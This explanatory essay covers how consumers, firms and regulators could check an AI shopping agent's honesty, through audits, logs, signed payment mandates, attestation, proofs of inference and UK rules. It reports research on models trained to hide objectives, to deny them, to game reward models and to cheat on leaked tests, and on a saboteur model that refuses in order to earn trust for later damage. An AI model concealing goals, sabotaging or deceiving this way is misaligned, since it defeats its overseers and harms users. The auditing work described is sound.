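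Across the 24 endpoints, more expensive ones were not measurably more accurate, though a sample that small could miss a moderate effect. The results for the three services can't be assumed to hold for the other 14, which the researchers didn't test in this way.

### Who could run these tests for Ana

Ana can't test the model through her agent, because the operator's system prompt changes the answers and the agent would differ from a bare reference copy even if the provider was honest. When Zhu and colleagues secretly added prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, the rank-based test detected them in 86% to 90% of trials on average. Those prompts change a model's behaviour drastically, so a line about partner airlines would probably be much harder to detect.

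Her travel firm is in a better position, because it calls the model directly. If it rents an open-weight model, it can compare the service with the published weights. If it buys a closed model from a reseller, it can compare the answers with those of the official service. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating some of the checks every day or every few thousand requests, since a reseller can change models at any time.

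If the travel firm buys a closed model from the company that made it, it has nothing to compare the answers with. Zhang and colleagues used the official services as their standard, so their audit can't show whether OpenAI or Google always runs the model it names. The firm can save answers to a fixed set of prompts and watch for changes, but this wouldn't detect a provider that had served a quantised copy from the first day.

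## Inspection of a model's internals, and what open weights add

All of these audits rely on a model's answers. An auditor who could examine a closed model's internal computations might find a bias toward certain sellers without having to trigger it in the model's answers. The companies that make these models rarely give outsiders this access, and researchers disagree about how much an audit needs it.

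### The dispute over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) starts from the weaknesses of tests that use only inputs and outputs:

1. A model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all. Testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger.
2. Testers see only the whole system. If a filter blocks bad answers, they can't tell whether the model behind it is sound.
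3. The result depends on which inputs the testers pick, and a developer who knows their picks can correct those answers and leave the flaw in place.
4. Models' explanations of their own decisions are unreliable. So are methods that infer a model's reasons from how its answers change with the input.
5. When a test does find a fault, it gives little indication of the cause.

White-box access avoids some of these problems. An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, which lets her search for failures instead of guessing. She can also look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' politics. Tests can only add more cases in which it didn't. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's internal computations whether the user is conservative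 or liberal. An auditor could check for information about wealth in the same way if she suspected an agent of showing rich users more expensive flights. This check isn't conclusive, because the information may be there in a form that the classifier can't read.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation, internal test results and details of how the company deploys the system, which they call outside-the-box access. They conclude that every audit should state what access the auditor had, and that closer scrutiny requires more access. To limit leaks, a company could let auditors run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or have them work on its premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites.

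*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) examines how little access would still be useful. It compares access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the finished model. The first three can't establish how a system behaves, because the same data, procedure or design can produce many different models. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking of posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. An auditor who saw that rule might have questioned it, but would have needed to examine the ranking itself to find out the rule's effect.

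Only the finished model provides evidence about the particular system under audit, and the least intrusive way to examine it is to send it inputs and observe its outputs. Cen and Alur compare this black-box access to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. The company reveals no trade secrets, and the auditor can reuse the test when the company changes its model. Cen and Alur therefore treat black-box access as the minimum for any audit, though they accept that it can't show what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice.

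The results of a black-box audit may not match how the system behaves in practice. Models can often recognise tests, and a company can connect a different model to the interface that auditors use. Cen and Alur list this kind of manipulation among the problems still to solve, but they also write that the results are guaranteed to match, which is too strong.

Both papers support using black-box tests, and neither claims they are always enough. They differ over what to add. Cen and Alur consider full access often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work on many systems can't be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues think serious scrutiny depends on full access.

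How much access a company offers may also depend on who bears the burden of proof. If an auditor must assume that an agent is honest until they find evidence otherwise, its operator gains by releasing as little data as possible. The operator has a reason to open its records if it must show that commissions don't affect its agent's choices. Cen and Alur make this point about a New York City law on hiring software, which requires "statistically significant" bias audits but doesn't specify which assumption the auditor should start from.

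### Reading and changing a model's computations

For each token a language model processes, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. These lists are hard to interpret because a single number can help represent many unrelated ideas.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers label each pattern, for example "criticism of government", by reading the texts in which it is strongest. If a pattern labelled "advertising" were active whenever an agent described one airline's flights, an auditor would have a reason to test how the agent treats that airline. The labels are approximate, and some patterns are active for several unrelated subjects.

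A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its output. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which averaged (2, 5, 1) when the model answered honestly and (2, 1, 1) when it answered dishonestly. The difference, (0, 4, 0), is the steering vector. Adding it to the layer's activations while the model writes should push the model toward honest answers, and an auditor can compare its answers with and without the vector.

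### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested auditing methods with a game. They trained a flaw into a model, and four teams of researchers tried to find it without knowing what it was.

The flaw concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models have about 50 strange preferences, such as favoring answers that end with film recommendations. Further training taught it to satisfy those preferences and conceal that it was doing so. It put high scores ahead of the user's interests, much as a dishonest shopping agent puts a sponsor's interests first.

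Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. Four teams are too few to show which methods made the difference, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator that can repeat the game many times. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. The most important tools were those for reading the model's activations and searching its training data. The investigator may succeed less often in other cases, because the researchers used this same game to develop it.

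The game's results support Casper and colleagues' argument, but only some of those results apply to open weights. A company can publish a model's weights and keep its training data secret, so outsiders can't search the data.

Black-box methods also produced some clues in the original game. When the model continued a text that described the assistant in the third person, 11.4% of samples revealed something about the preferences. At that rate, 25 samples would give a 95% chance of at least one clue. When the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own, the rate was 1.2%, and a 95% chance of a clue would require 249 samples.

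*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a later copy of the model, made by repeating the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and then training it further not to confess. Both black-box methods worked less well on this copy than on the original, revealing almost nothing in 100 attempts each. A sparse autoencoder found a pattern that was active where the model satisfied one of the odd preferences, but the pattern was also active on chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the pattern would have helped an auditor who didn't.

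### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* tested auditing tools on many more models. Its main set consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours resemble commercial steering. For example, one version subtly promotes itself, and another encourages users to become emotionally attached to it.

To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 6,000 sample conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, either with examples of evasive answers alone or with penalties for confessing as well. This gave four combinations of training for each of 14 behaviours, or 56 models in total.

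An automated investigator, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows the results for the best tools and some of the worst. "Generated prompts" means another model, instead of the investigator, wrote many varied inputs for the tool.

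| Tools | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

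White-box tools helped only on some models. Among models given the milder training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool for those that had learned from documents, but stayed at about 34% for those that had learned from conversations. Among models given the harsher training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

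The best black-box tool also worked better on the models trained on documents, where it found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs. Judging by the published averages, it found the behaviour in only about 31% of runs on the models trained on conversations. I think those models are more relevant to Ana, because an operator that wanted its agent to promote partner airlines would presumably train it on sample conversations.

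Behaviours are easier to detect when they appear often in ordinary use. Ordinary chat reliably exposed the models that promoted themselves, flattered users or sought attachment, because they did so in many of their answers. But it rarely exposed a version that gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped with that version either. When the researchers had it write the user's messages, it invented users from Anthropic, which led the investigator to the hidden behaviour. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. The same method might expose an agent that steered only business travellers.

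White-box tools can also mislead an auditor. Models steered with the honesty vector often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time investigating them. In other cases, the tool found good evidence, but the investigator didn't use it. For example, the sparse autoencoder picked out patterns related to the format of programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

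White-box tools may do better or worse in practice than these results suggest. A behaviour planted through brief, narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a model than a bias the model picks up gradually, so real cases could be harder to detect. On the other hand, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence.

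### Controls that an app leaves out

The three best tools in *AuditBench* count as black-box because they only send the model text and read what it writes back, but a shopping-app customer like Ana can't use any of them. The app wraps everything she types in the format of a user's message, so she can't give the model raw text to continue, make it write her side of the conversation, or write the first words of its answer. Even the investigator with ordinary chat could write the model's system prompt, which Ana can't do. Her chance of exposing a trained-in bias through the app is therefore probably lower than that investigator's 35.5%.

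A closed model's API, the interface through which software sends it requests, usually offers more controls. Ana's travel firm writes its own system prompt, so it can run paired tests on the model it rents. The provider decides whether the firm can also use the other controls.

With open weights, anyone who runs the model has all of these controls. In these experiments, the controls were more useful than the ability to read the activations. A dispute framed only as black-box versus white-box access can obscure this, because "black-box" covers both an app's chat window and complete control over the model's input text. A provider that wanted to help auditors without releasing its weights could start by offering them raw text completion.

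### What open weights leave unseen

An operator can advertise that its agent runs on a well-known open-weight model and still use a line in the system prompt to steer customers toward sponsors. Inspecting the weights wouldn't reveal this, because an honest competitor's agent could use the same weights. The operator could also connect the agent to a ranking service that puts partner airlines first, or accept commissions under contracts that never reach the model. Outside-the-box access would help Ana more than white-box access in all these cases.

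The published weights may not be the ones that are running. *AuditBench* needed only a few thousand conversations to plant a hidden behaviour in a copy of a model that anyone can download. An operator could do the same and truthfully say that its agent is "based on" the original. The tests for model substitution can catch some of these changes, but they don't help a customer who can reach the model only through the operator's agent.

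The table compares what a customer can do in four cases. "On a copy" means she can download and examine the published weights, but cannot be sure that the firm uses the same ones.

| What a customer can do | Closed app | Closed API | Open weights run by a firm | Open weights run by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the system prompt | No | Yes | On a copy | Yes |
| Use raw text completion | No | Sometimes | On a copy | Yes |
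| Read the activations | No | No | On a copy | Yes |
| Read all of the reasoning text | Seldom | Seldom | On a copy | Yes |
| Know which weights produced an answer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Know all of the agent's instructions | No | Only those she writes | No | Yes, if the code is open too |
| See how booking sites rank flights, and who pays them | No | No | No | No |

The last column requires hardware that most people don't have. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes of memory, and a 4-bit copy still needs 35. A user who runs a smaller model instead has more control over the agent, but it may choose worse flights. She also still depends on whoever trained the model, because a trainer can, at least in theory, plant behaviours that no efficient test can find.

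Few users will inspect a model themselves, but with open weights they can rely on other people's inspections. If one researcher finds that a published model favours a particular airline, the finding applies to everyone who runs the same file, and others can repeat the test. The file also stays the same, while a provider can change a closed model at any time.

### The agent's explanation and its reasoning text

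Ana can ask the agent why it chose the $612 flight, but Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models' explanations tend not to match their actual reasoning. Later experiments show that the mismatch can be large.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model that answered questions as if it knew the user was a woman but, when asked directly, said it had no information about the user's gender. A shopping agent could be trained in the same way to show expensive products to users it takes to be rich, and to deny doing so. The researchers then compared ways of uncovering the secret. As in *AuditBench*, white-box tools helped, but black-box methods, such as starting the model's reply with "My secret is:", worked best.

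The copy of Marks and colleagues' model provides a closer parallel to shopping. It answered a question about photosynthesis and then recommended two documentaries. When the user asked why, the version not yet trained to conceal its objective attributed the recommendations to biases in its training, while the version trained to conceal it called them "valuable suggestions". The extra training stopped the model from admitting the bias but left the habit as strong as before.

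An explanation is still useful because Ana can check the facts in it, such as the agent's claim that the $540 flight has no baggage allowance. But she shouldn't treat the agent's account of its own motives as evidence of honesty. If it admits that sponsors influenced the choice, that is worth following up, but it isn't proof, since models sometimes confess to things they haven't done.

A model's reasoning text is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model uses it to produce the answer. In Maier and colleagues' sponsored-flight experiments, the reasoning often mentioned the sponsorship when the reply to the user did not, so a customer who could read the reasoning would often have learned about the sponsorship.

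Anthropic tested its auditing methods in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor who didn't know which were which had two hours to sort them. He had help from an automated tester, which had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and he classified all five models correctly.

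In one transcript, an employee claims emergency authority and orders the model to release another AI system without permission. The model checks the rules, finds that the claimed authority doesn't exist and refuses. Someone who read only the reply would have counted it as good behaviour, but in its reasoning the model refers to a "hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic and considers whether refusing would earn it more trust, and so more freedom to do damage later.

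The automated tester on its own identified only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged incriminating passages in individual transcripts from the other two, but this evidence was lost when it averaged the scores and wrote its overall summary. The human auditor identified the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An auditor who pooled thousands of customers' records from a shopping agent could make the same mistake by looking only at averages.

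Reasoning text without any sign of steering is much weaker evidence. A model may not write down everything that influences its answer, and Cywiński and colleagues cite work in which models exploited leaked test cases for programming problems without disclosing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one agent in ten has instructions to favour sponsors. Sponsors appear in such an agent's reasoning in 60% of sessions, while an honest agent's reasoning wrongly suggests a sponsor in 1%. If Ana sees a sponsor mentioned in her agent's reasoning, the chance that it has such instructions rises from 10% to 87%. If she sees none, the chance falls only to about 4%, and it would be higher if the agent had learned to keep sponsors out of its reasoning.

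The saboteurs in Anthropic's test had no training in hiding their aims, and Treutlein and colleagues expect that such training would make a model harder to catch. If a company penalised a model for mentioning sponsors in its reasoning, the model might stop mentioning them but still favour them, just as the photosynthesis model stopped mentioning its habit but kept it. Ana would therefore need to know how the provider had trained the model to judge how much weight to give its reasoning text. She usually can't read a closed model's full reasoning anyway.

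## Logs, signed authorisations and proofs of computation

A model's reasoning text is useful evidence only if the model wrote it while booking Ana's flight, but the firm that stores the text could edit it before she reads it. The same is true of any other record she asks for after a bad booking. Engineers have developed logs that a firm can't secretly change, signatures that show what a user approved, and several ways to prove which program ran on a remote computer.

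### What a useful log contains

Ana's travel firm could give her a log of the whole run. The table lists what the log should contain and who else has a record of each item.

| What the log records | In Ana's case | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nonstop if possible, one bag, under $700 | Ana |
| Instructions in force | The full system prompt and its version | The model's provider |
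| Tool calls | Each search, with its dates, filters and sort order | The booking site |
| Options retrieved | 38 flights, with the price and time of each quote | The booking site |
| Model calls | The model and the tokens charged for each call | The model's provider |
| Payment | $612, the airline, the card and Ana's approval | The bank and the airline |

It matters who writes a log, because a log that only the operator writes is the operator's own account of its conduct. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check a claim about an agent until the claim specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records.

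The details of each action also matter. Zhao notes that a current draft of an internet standard for agents requires logs to include the action requested, but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log that listed only "search" and "payment" would not show Ana whether the search had filtered out airlines that pay no commission. The details would also show her whether the agent had repeated the same search five times, which is relevant to claim 2 (that the work was needed).

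### Chaining the entries

The operator can edit an ordinary log. If the agent found the $540 flight and passed it over, the operator could change the fare to $640 before sending Ana the log.

Hash chaining makes such edits detectable. Each entry gets a short code, called a hash, computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's code. A toy version adds the entry's dollar amount to the previous code, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits.

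| Entry | Content | Code | Code if entry 1 says $640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found a flight at $540 | 980 | 680 |
| 2 | Found a flight at $612 | 904 | 804 |
| 3 | Paid $612 | 092 | 392 |

The first code, 980, is the last three digits of 37 × 540 = 19,980. The second, 904, is the last three digits of 37 × (980 + 612) = 58,904. If the operator changes the first entry but not the codes, the codes no longer match the log. This toy version is easy to cheat, because a fare of $1,540 would also give 980. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that also gives each entry a sequence number, so a deleted entry leaves a gap.

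*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and a related design, Certificate Transparency, is already used across the internet.

The operator can still change the entry and recalculate every code after it. The new chain, ending in 392, is consistent, so only someone who kept the old final code, 092, can detect the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore warns that a log kept under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) addresses this by storing a code on a public blockchain at regular intervals. More simply, the operator could send Ana the final code with her receipt.

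Chaining can't show that an entry was false from the start or that the operator left one out. If the operator omits the $540 flight before calculating any codes, every code will still match the log. To find the omission, someone has to compare the log with the booking site's record of what it sent the agent.

Under Zhao's rules for reaching a verdict, one proven exception is enough to refute a claim such as "the agent never buys without approval". Supporting the claim requires an independent record of every purchase, and the claim stays undecided if a necessary record is missing. Ana's card statement is an independent record of purchases on that card, but it doesn't cover purchases through other accounts.

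### Signed authorisations

In the earlier example, an agent bought a shirt that its user had told it only to find. Luitel explains how every firm's records could still be accurate. The user may have given the agent's app permission to use her shop account weeks earlier, and the retailer accepts the order because this permission is still valid. The firm that provides the agent doesn't pass on her instruction not to buy, and each firm may identify the customer and the agent differently.

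Luitel proposes that the user approve a structured version of each task before the agent starts, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The agent's provider would sign this authorisation and attach a random task reference to every request, and each firm would save the reference with its records. If the agent tried to buy something anyway, the retailer would compare the order with the signed limits at checkout and reject it.

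Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides some of this. Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, Ana's booking would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent chooses a flight, and the airline signs a checkout document with the details and price.
2. A program called the trusted surface shows Ana the checkout and asks her to approve it, for example with her fingerprint. This program must be ordinary software, not a language model.
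3. The trusted surface signs two mandates. One authorises the purchase, and the other authorises a payment of $612 to that airline from a particular card. Both contain a hash of the airline's checkout, so nobody can use them for a different one.
4. The airline verifies the purchase mandate. The firm that holds Ana's card details and the airline's payment processor verify the payment mandate.
5. The airline and the payment processor return signed receipts.

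Ana can also authorise a purchase in advance by approving limits, such as a maximum price, a list of sellers and an expiry time. The agent then signs the final mandates with its own key, and the airline and the payment firms check that the purchase is within her limits.

In a dispute, the parties put the mandates and receipts together and recalculate the hashes. This can establish what the airline offered, what Ana or her agent approved, and whether the payment matched. In the shirt example, a user who asked only for a search would have signed no mandate. A retailer that followed AP2 would have refused the order, and one that accepted it anyway would have no mandate to show. AP2 doesn't help if the retailer still accepts orders based on an old account permission. It also doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long firms must keep the records.

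The strength of a mandate depends on who holds the key that signs it. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the key can belong to the user, with a credential from an outside issuer, or to the firm that provides the agent. One firm can also play every role in the protocol. If Ana's travel firm ran the approval screen and held the key, the mandate would show only that the firm claimed she had approved. Zhao similarly distinguishes a confirmation in an agent's own chat window from a permission that a separate server issued before the agent acted.

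AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop malicious web pages from hijacking an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. However, the protocol only limits the loss from a bad choice of product. If Ana sets a maximum of $700, an agent that books the $612 flight instead of the $540 one passes every check. The built-in limits cover things like amounts, sellers, dates and specific product codes, and none can require the agent to choose the best flight.

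AP2 is still under development. Google has given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on payments.

### Attestation from trusted hardware

A mandate shows what Ana approved but not which model chose the flight or how much work it did. Attestation can provide evidence of both. It relies on a chip with a protected area, called an enclave, which is designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what runs inside it. A typical check has these steps:

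1. The provider loads the program and the model's weights into the enclave, and the chip calculates a hash of them.
2. Ana's software sends a random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old attestation.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
4. Ana's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the published hash of the promised program and weights.
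5. It encrypts her request so that only this enclave can read it.

The chip runs the model only once, in the ordinary way, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the method as fast. Some consumers already use a service of this kind, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in 2024 and built to protect privacy rather than to check bills. An iPhone sends requests only to servers that can attest to running software Apple has publicly logged.

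Ana would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), that means trusting the manufacturer's keys, the chip's internal software and its resistance to side channels, which are clues, such as timing, that leak secrets. The provider also keeps the machine in its own building, so it has plenty of opportunity to attack the machine. The method works only on chips that have this feature, and Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

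Somebody also has to know what the hashed program does. If its code is secret, Ana learns only that the same program ran today as last week.

A smaller enclave could only count tokens and sign the total. Hoque and colleagues point out that this would verify how many tokens the provider used for visible text. But a provider could feed invented reasoning into the counter and get a validly signed count, so counting hidden reasoning reliably requires running the model itself under attestation. The researchers discuss this as a possible defence but have not built it, and they consider its cost at large scale an open question.

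### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short code that binds the provider to those weights without revealing them. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that a model with those weights produced this output from this input.

The customer can check the proof with far less work than running the model. This is like checking a long multiplication by its remainders. Suppose someone claims that 4,837 × 2,916 = 14,104,792. Divided by 11, the two factors leave remainders of 8 and 1, so the product should leave 8 × 1 = 8. The claimed answer leaves 9, so it is wrong. If the checker picks the divisor at random after seeing the answer, a cheat can't choose a wrong answer to suit it. Most proofs for large models use a technique called sumcheck, which also relies on random challenges.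 It checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

Creating the proof takes much longer, though the time has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, at 803 seconds for each new token. Newer systems prove a whole sequence at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics chip. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and the proof costs about 6.4 cents.

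Ana's 300,000 tokens would fill about 73 sequences of that length. At Solberg's rates, proving them would take almost two hours on one chip and cost about $4.70, more than the $3.00 she paid for the tokens. The provider could prove the sequences in parallel, or prove only a random sample.

The proof also applies to a slightly different model. A proof needs exact arithmetic, but ordinary models use rounded decimals and their results vary with the hardware, so Sable uses a version of the model that calculates entirely in whole numbers. The two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, so a provider would have to serve the whole-number version to customers and tell them how well it performs.

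Sable is suitable only for open-weight models, because each proof leaks a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them. Anthropic has developed FlashProve, which hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles about 111 tokens a second on one chip for a model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. But by default each proof checks only one token of the answer, and if the provider cuts an answer short, it still passes as complete.

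Methods that require less computation give weaker guarantees. Song's system lets the provider run its ordinary model and then proves randomly chosen pieces of the computation. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the work in every answer without being caught. Lowering that share to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much proving work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces cryptographic assumptions with experimental evidence that different computations leave distinguishable traces. The provider needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run of a model with 7 billion weights, compared with 388 seconds to prove a run with an older cryptographic system.

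A provider can steer the result and still produce a valid proof if it controls the random numbers that the model uses to pick each word. Suppose an unbiased agent books the sponsor's flight in 35% of runs. The provider could rerun the task until the agent booked that flight, which would take about three attempts on average, and then send Ana a genuine proof of the final run. Sable prevents this by deriving the random numbers from a value that the customer supplies.

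### Running the work again

A third party can also check a computation by repeating it, which requires a copy of the model but no special chips or proofs.

1. The provider saves the full input, the output, the settings and the random seed (the number from which the software derives its random choices) for every call.
2. After the calls are over, the third party picks some of them at random.
3. It runs the same model on the same input with the same seed.
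4. It compares the two results, allowing for small differences in rounding.

Different chips add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make their results differ. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Even a tiny difference can change one word of the answer and then every word after it. The checker therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, which gives a dishonest provider a little room to cheat, or both sides have to use software that always calculates in the same order.

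Rerunning a call costs about as much as the original, but rerunning a random sample is enough to deter regular cheating. Rerunning one call in a hundred would add about three cents to Ana's $3.00 bill.

The customer has to trust the third party, unless several parties do the work independently and a referee settles any disagreement. Xia and colleagues note that only one of the parties then has to be honest. However, the checker needs the weights, the full input and the random seed. Song points out that a customer of a closed model never has all of these, so only an auditor the provider gives access to could rerun the computation behind Ana's booking.

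### What a correct computation leaves open

If the travel firm's system prompt contained the earlier rule that puts partner airlines first, attestation would confirm that the program ran with this rule. A cryptographic proof would confirm that the promised model followed it. Ana would have excellent evidence that the computation was correct, even though the agent chose her flight for the airline's benefit.

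Song's system would commit the provider to its hidden instructions without revealing them, so Ana would know only that they hadn't changed. The commitment becomes useful if someone she trusts has read the instructions and published their hash. Attestation or a proof can then show that those instructions were in use when the agent booked her flight. Inspecting a copy of the system can't establish this. Neither method covers the data the agent received, so if the booking site left out the $540 flight, the agent computed correctly from an incomplete list.

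The table shows which claims each instrument can settle if it works as intended. It assumes that someone outside the firm keeps the log's final code, that Ana or an independent issuer controls the key for her authorisations, and that the last three methods cover the hidden reasoning.

| Claim | Chained log | Signed authorisation | Attestation | Proof of inference | Re-execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
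| 1. The bill matches the work | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The work was needed | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| 3. The promised model did it | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. No payment tilted the choice | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| 5. Others got no lower price | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| 6. The agent stayed within its authorisation | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |

A log helps with claim 5 because it records the exact time and terms of Ana's quote, which someone else can compare with other customers' quotes. For claim 1, proofs and attestation stop a provider from billing for tokens that no model generated, but they don't stop it from having the model generate more reasoning than the task needs.

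Re-execution can test claim 4 because an auditor can change the input. If the log contains the system prompt and every page the agent read, the auditor can remove the line about partner airlines and run Ana's own booking again. The earlier example of an airline's commission needed 59 runs of each version. At $3.00 a run, the two sets would cost $354, which is too much for one booking but very little for an audit of the whole firm.

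## Disclosure rules and independent auditors

Ana's travel firm is unlikely to give her its system prompt and a full log if she asks. A law could require the firm to publish some of this information, or to let an auditor see records that Ana can't.

### British rules for agents that compare deals

Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in March 2026. The CMA says that under existing law, a firm is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent.

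One of the CMA's examples closely resembles Ana's travel firm. A comparison service uses an agent to ask customers what they want and recommend the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects the service to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. The CMA also warns that an agent can mislead customers by omitting information. If Ana's firm were British and followed this guidance, she would learn that the agent had skipped airlines that pay no commission.

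That would help her with claim 4 (that no payment influenced the choice), but she would have only the firm's word for it. The disclosure is more credible than an ordinary promise because the CMA can fine the firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a false one. The guidance isn't binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but the consumer law behind it is.

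The law is less clear about general-purpose assistants. Downes writes in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know* that it is uncertain who is responsible when a platform such as ChatGPT directs someone to a fraudulent shop. It is also uncertain whether the usual refund rights for card payments cover purchases made inside an AI platform.

In November, the CMA and the regulators for finance, privacy and communications issued a joint statement through their shared body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The regulators asked firms to consider how to disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations, and who is responsible if something goes wrong, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). The forum then published a consumer report citing a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices, but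 only 11% trusted it to place an order.

People seem to trust agents more with comparing options than with placing orders, even though comparisons are harder to check. Caution about orders still makes sense, because a wrong payment can be hard to reverse, while a biased comparison does no damage until the user acts on it.

Many consumers want stricter rules on sponsorship. FashionUnited's *More than half of consumers interested in using Agentic AI tools* reports on a survey for the software company Commerce, in which 55% wanted AI shopping tools to identify sponsored content clearly and 46% thought sellers shouldn't be allowed to pay for preferential treatment. Labels alone might not be enough, since they made little measurable difference to people's choices in the eBook experiments.

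### What regulators could see of Muse

Before Meta launched its AI agent Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026, the CMA persuaded the company to make its terms and conditions fairer. But the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the regulator now needs "to examine carefully how Muse actually works in practice", LBC reported in *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*.

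Under the new terms, Meta must use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026). Meta also warns in the terms that Muse's outputs can be inaccurate. A user who got a poor deal would therefore have to show that Meta had been careless, and would probably need the agent's records to do so.

According to the *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that lets the ICO scrutinise the technology and users' feedback as Muse develops. The scheme concerns personal data, so it doesn't directly test any of the six claims. It could still produce relevant evidence, for example if Muse used a customer's income to decide which products to show her.

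Data protection law also puts the burden of proof on firms, which must be able to demonstrate on an ongoing basis that they comply, as the regulator's William Malcolm explains in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026). A similar rule for commissions would help Ana because it would give operators the reason Cen and Alur described for opening their records.

The financial regulator got less access. Its head of innovation said Meta had declined a suggestion to test Muse in the regulator's sandbox, a supervised trial, according to Media Drum World, citing WIRED. He added that such tests take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the regulator of its plans only the month before. Meta responded that it had engaged constructively with the relevant regulators.

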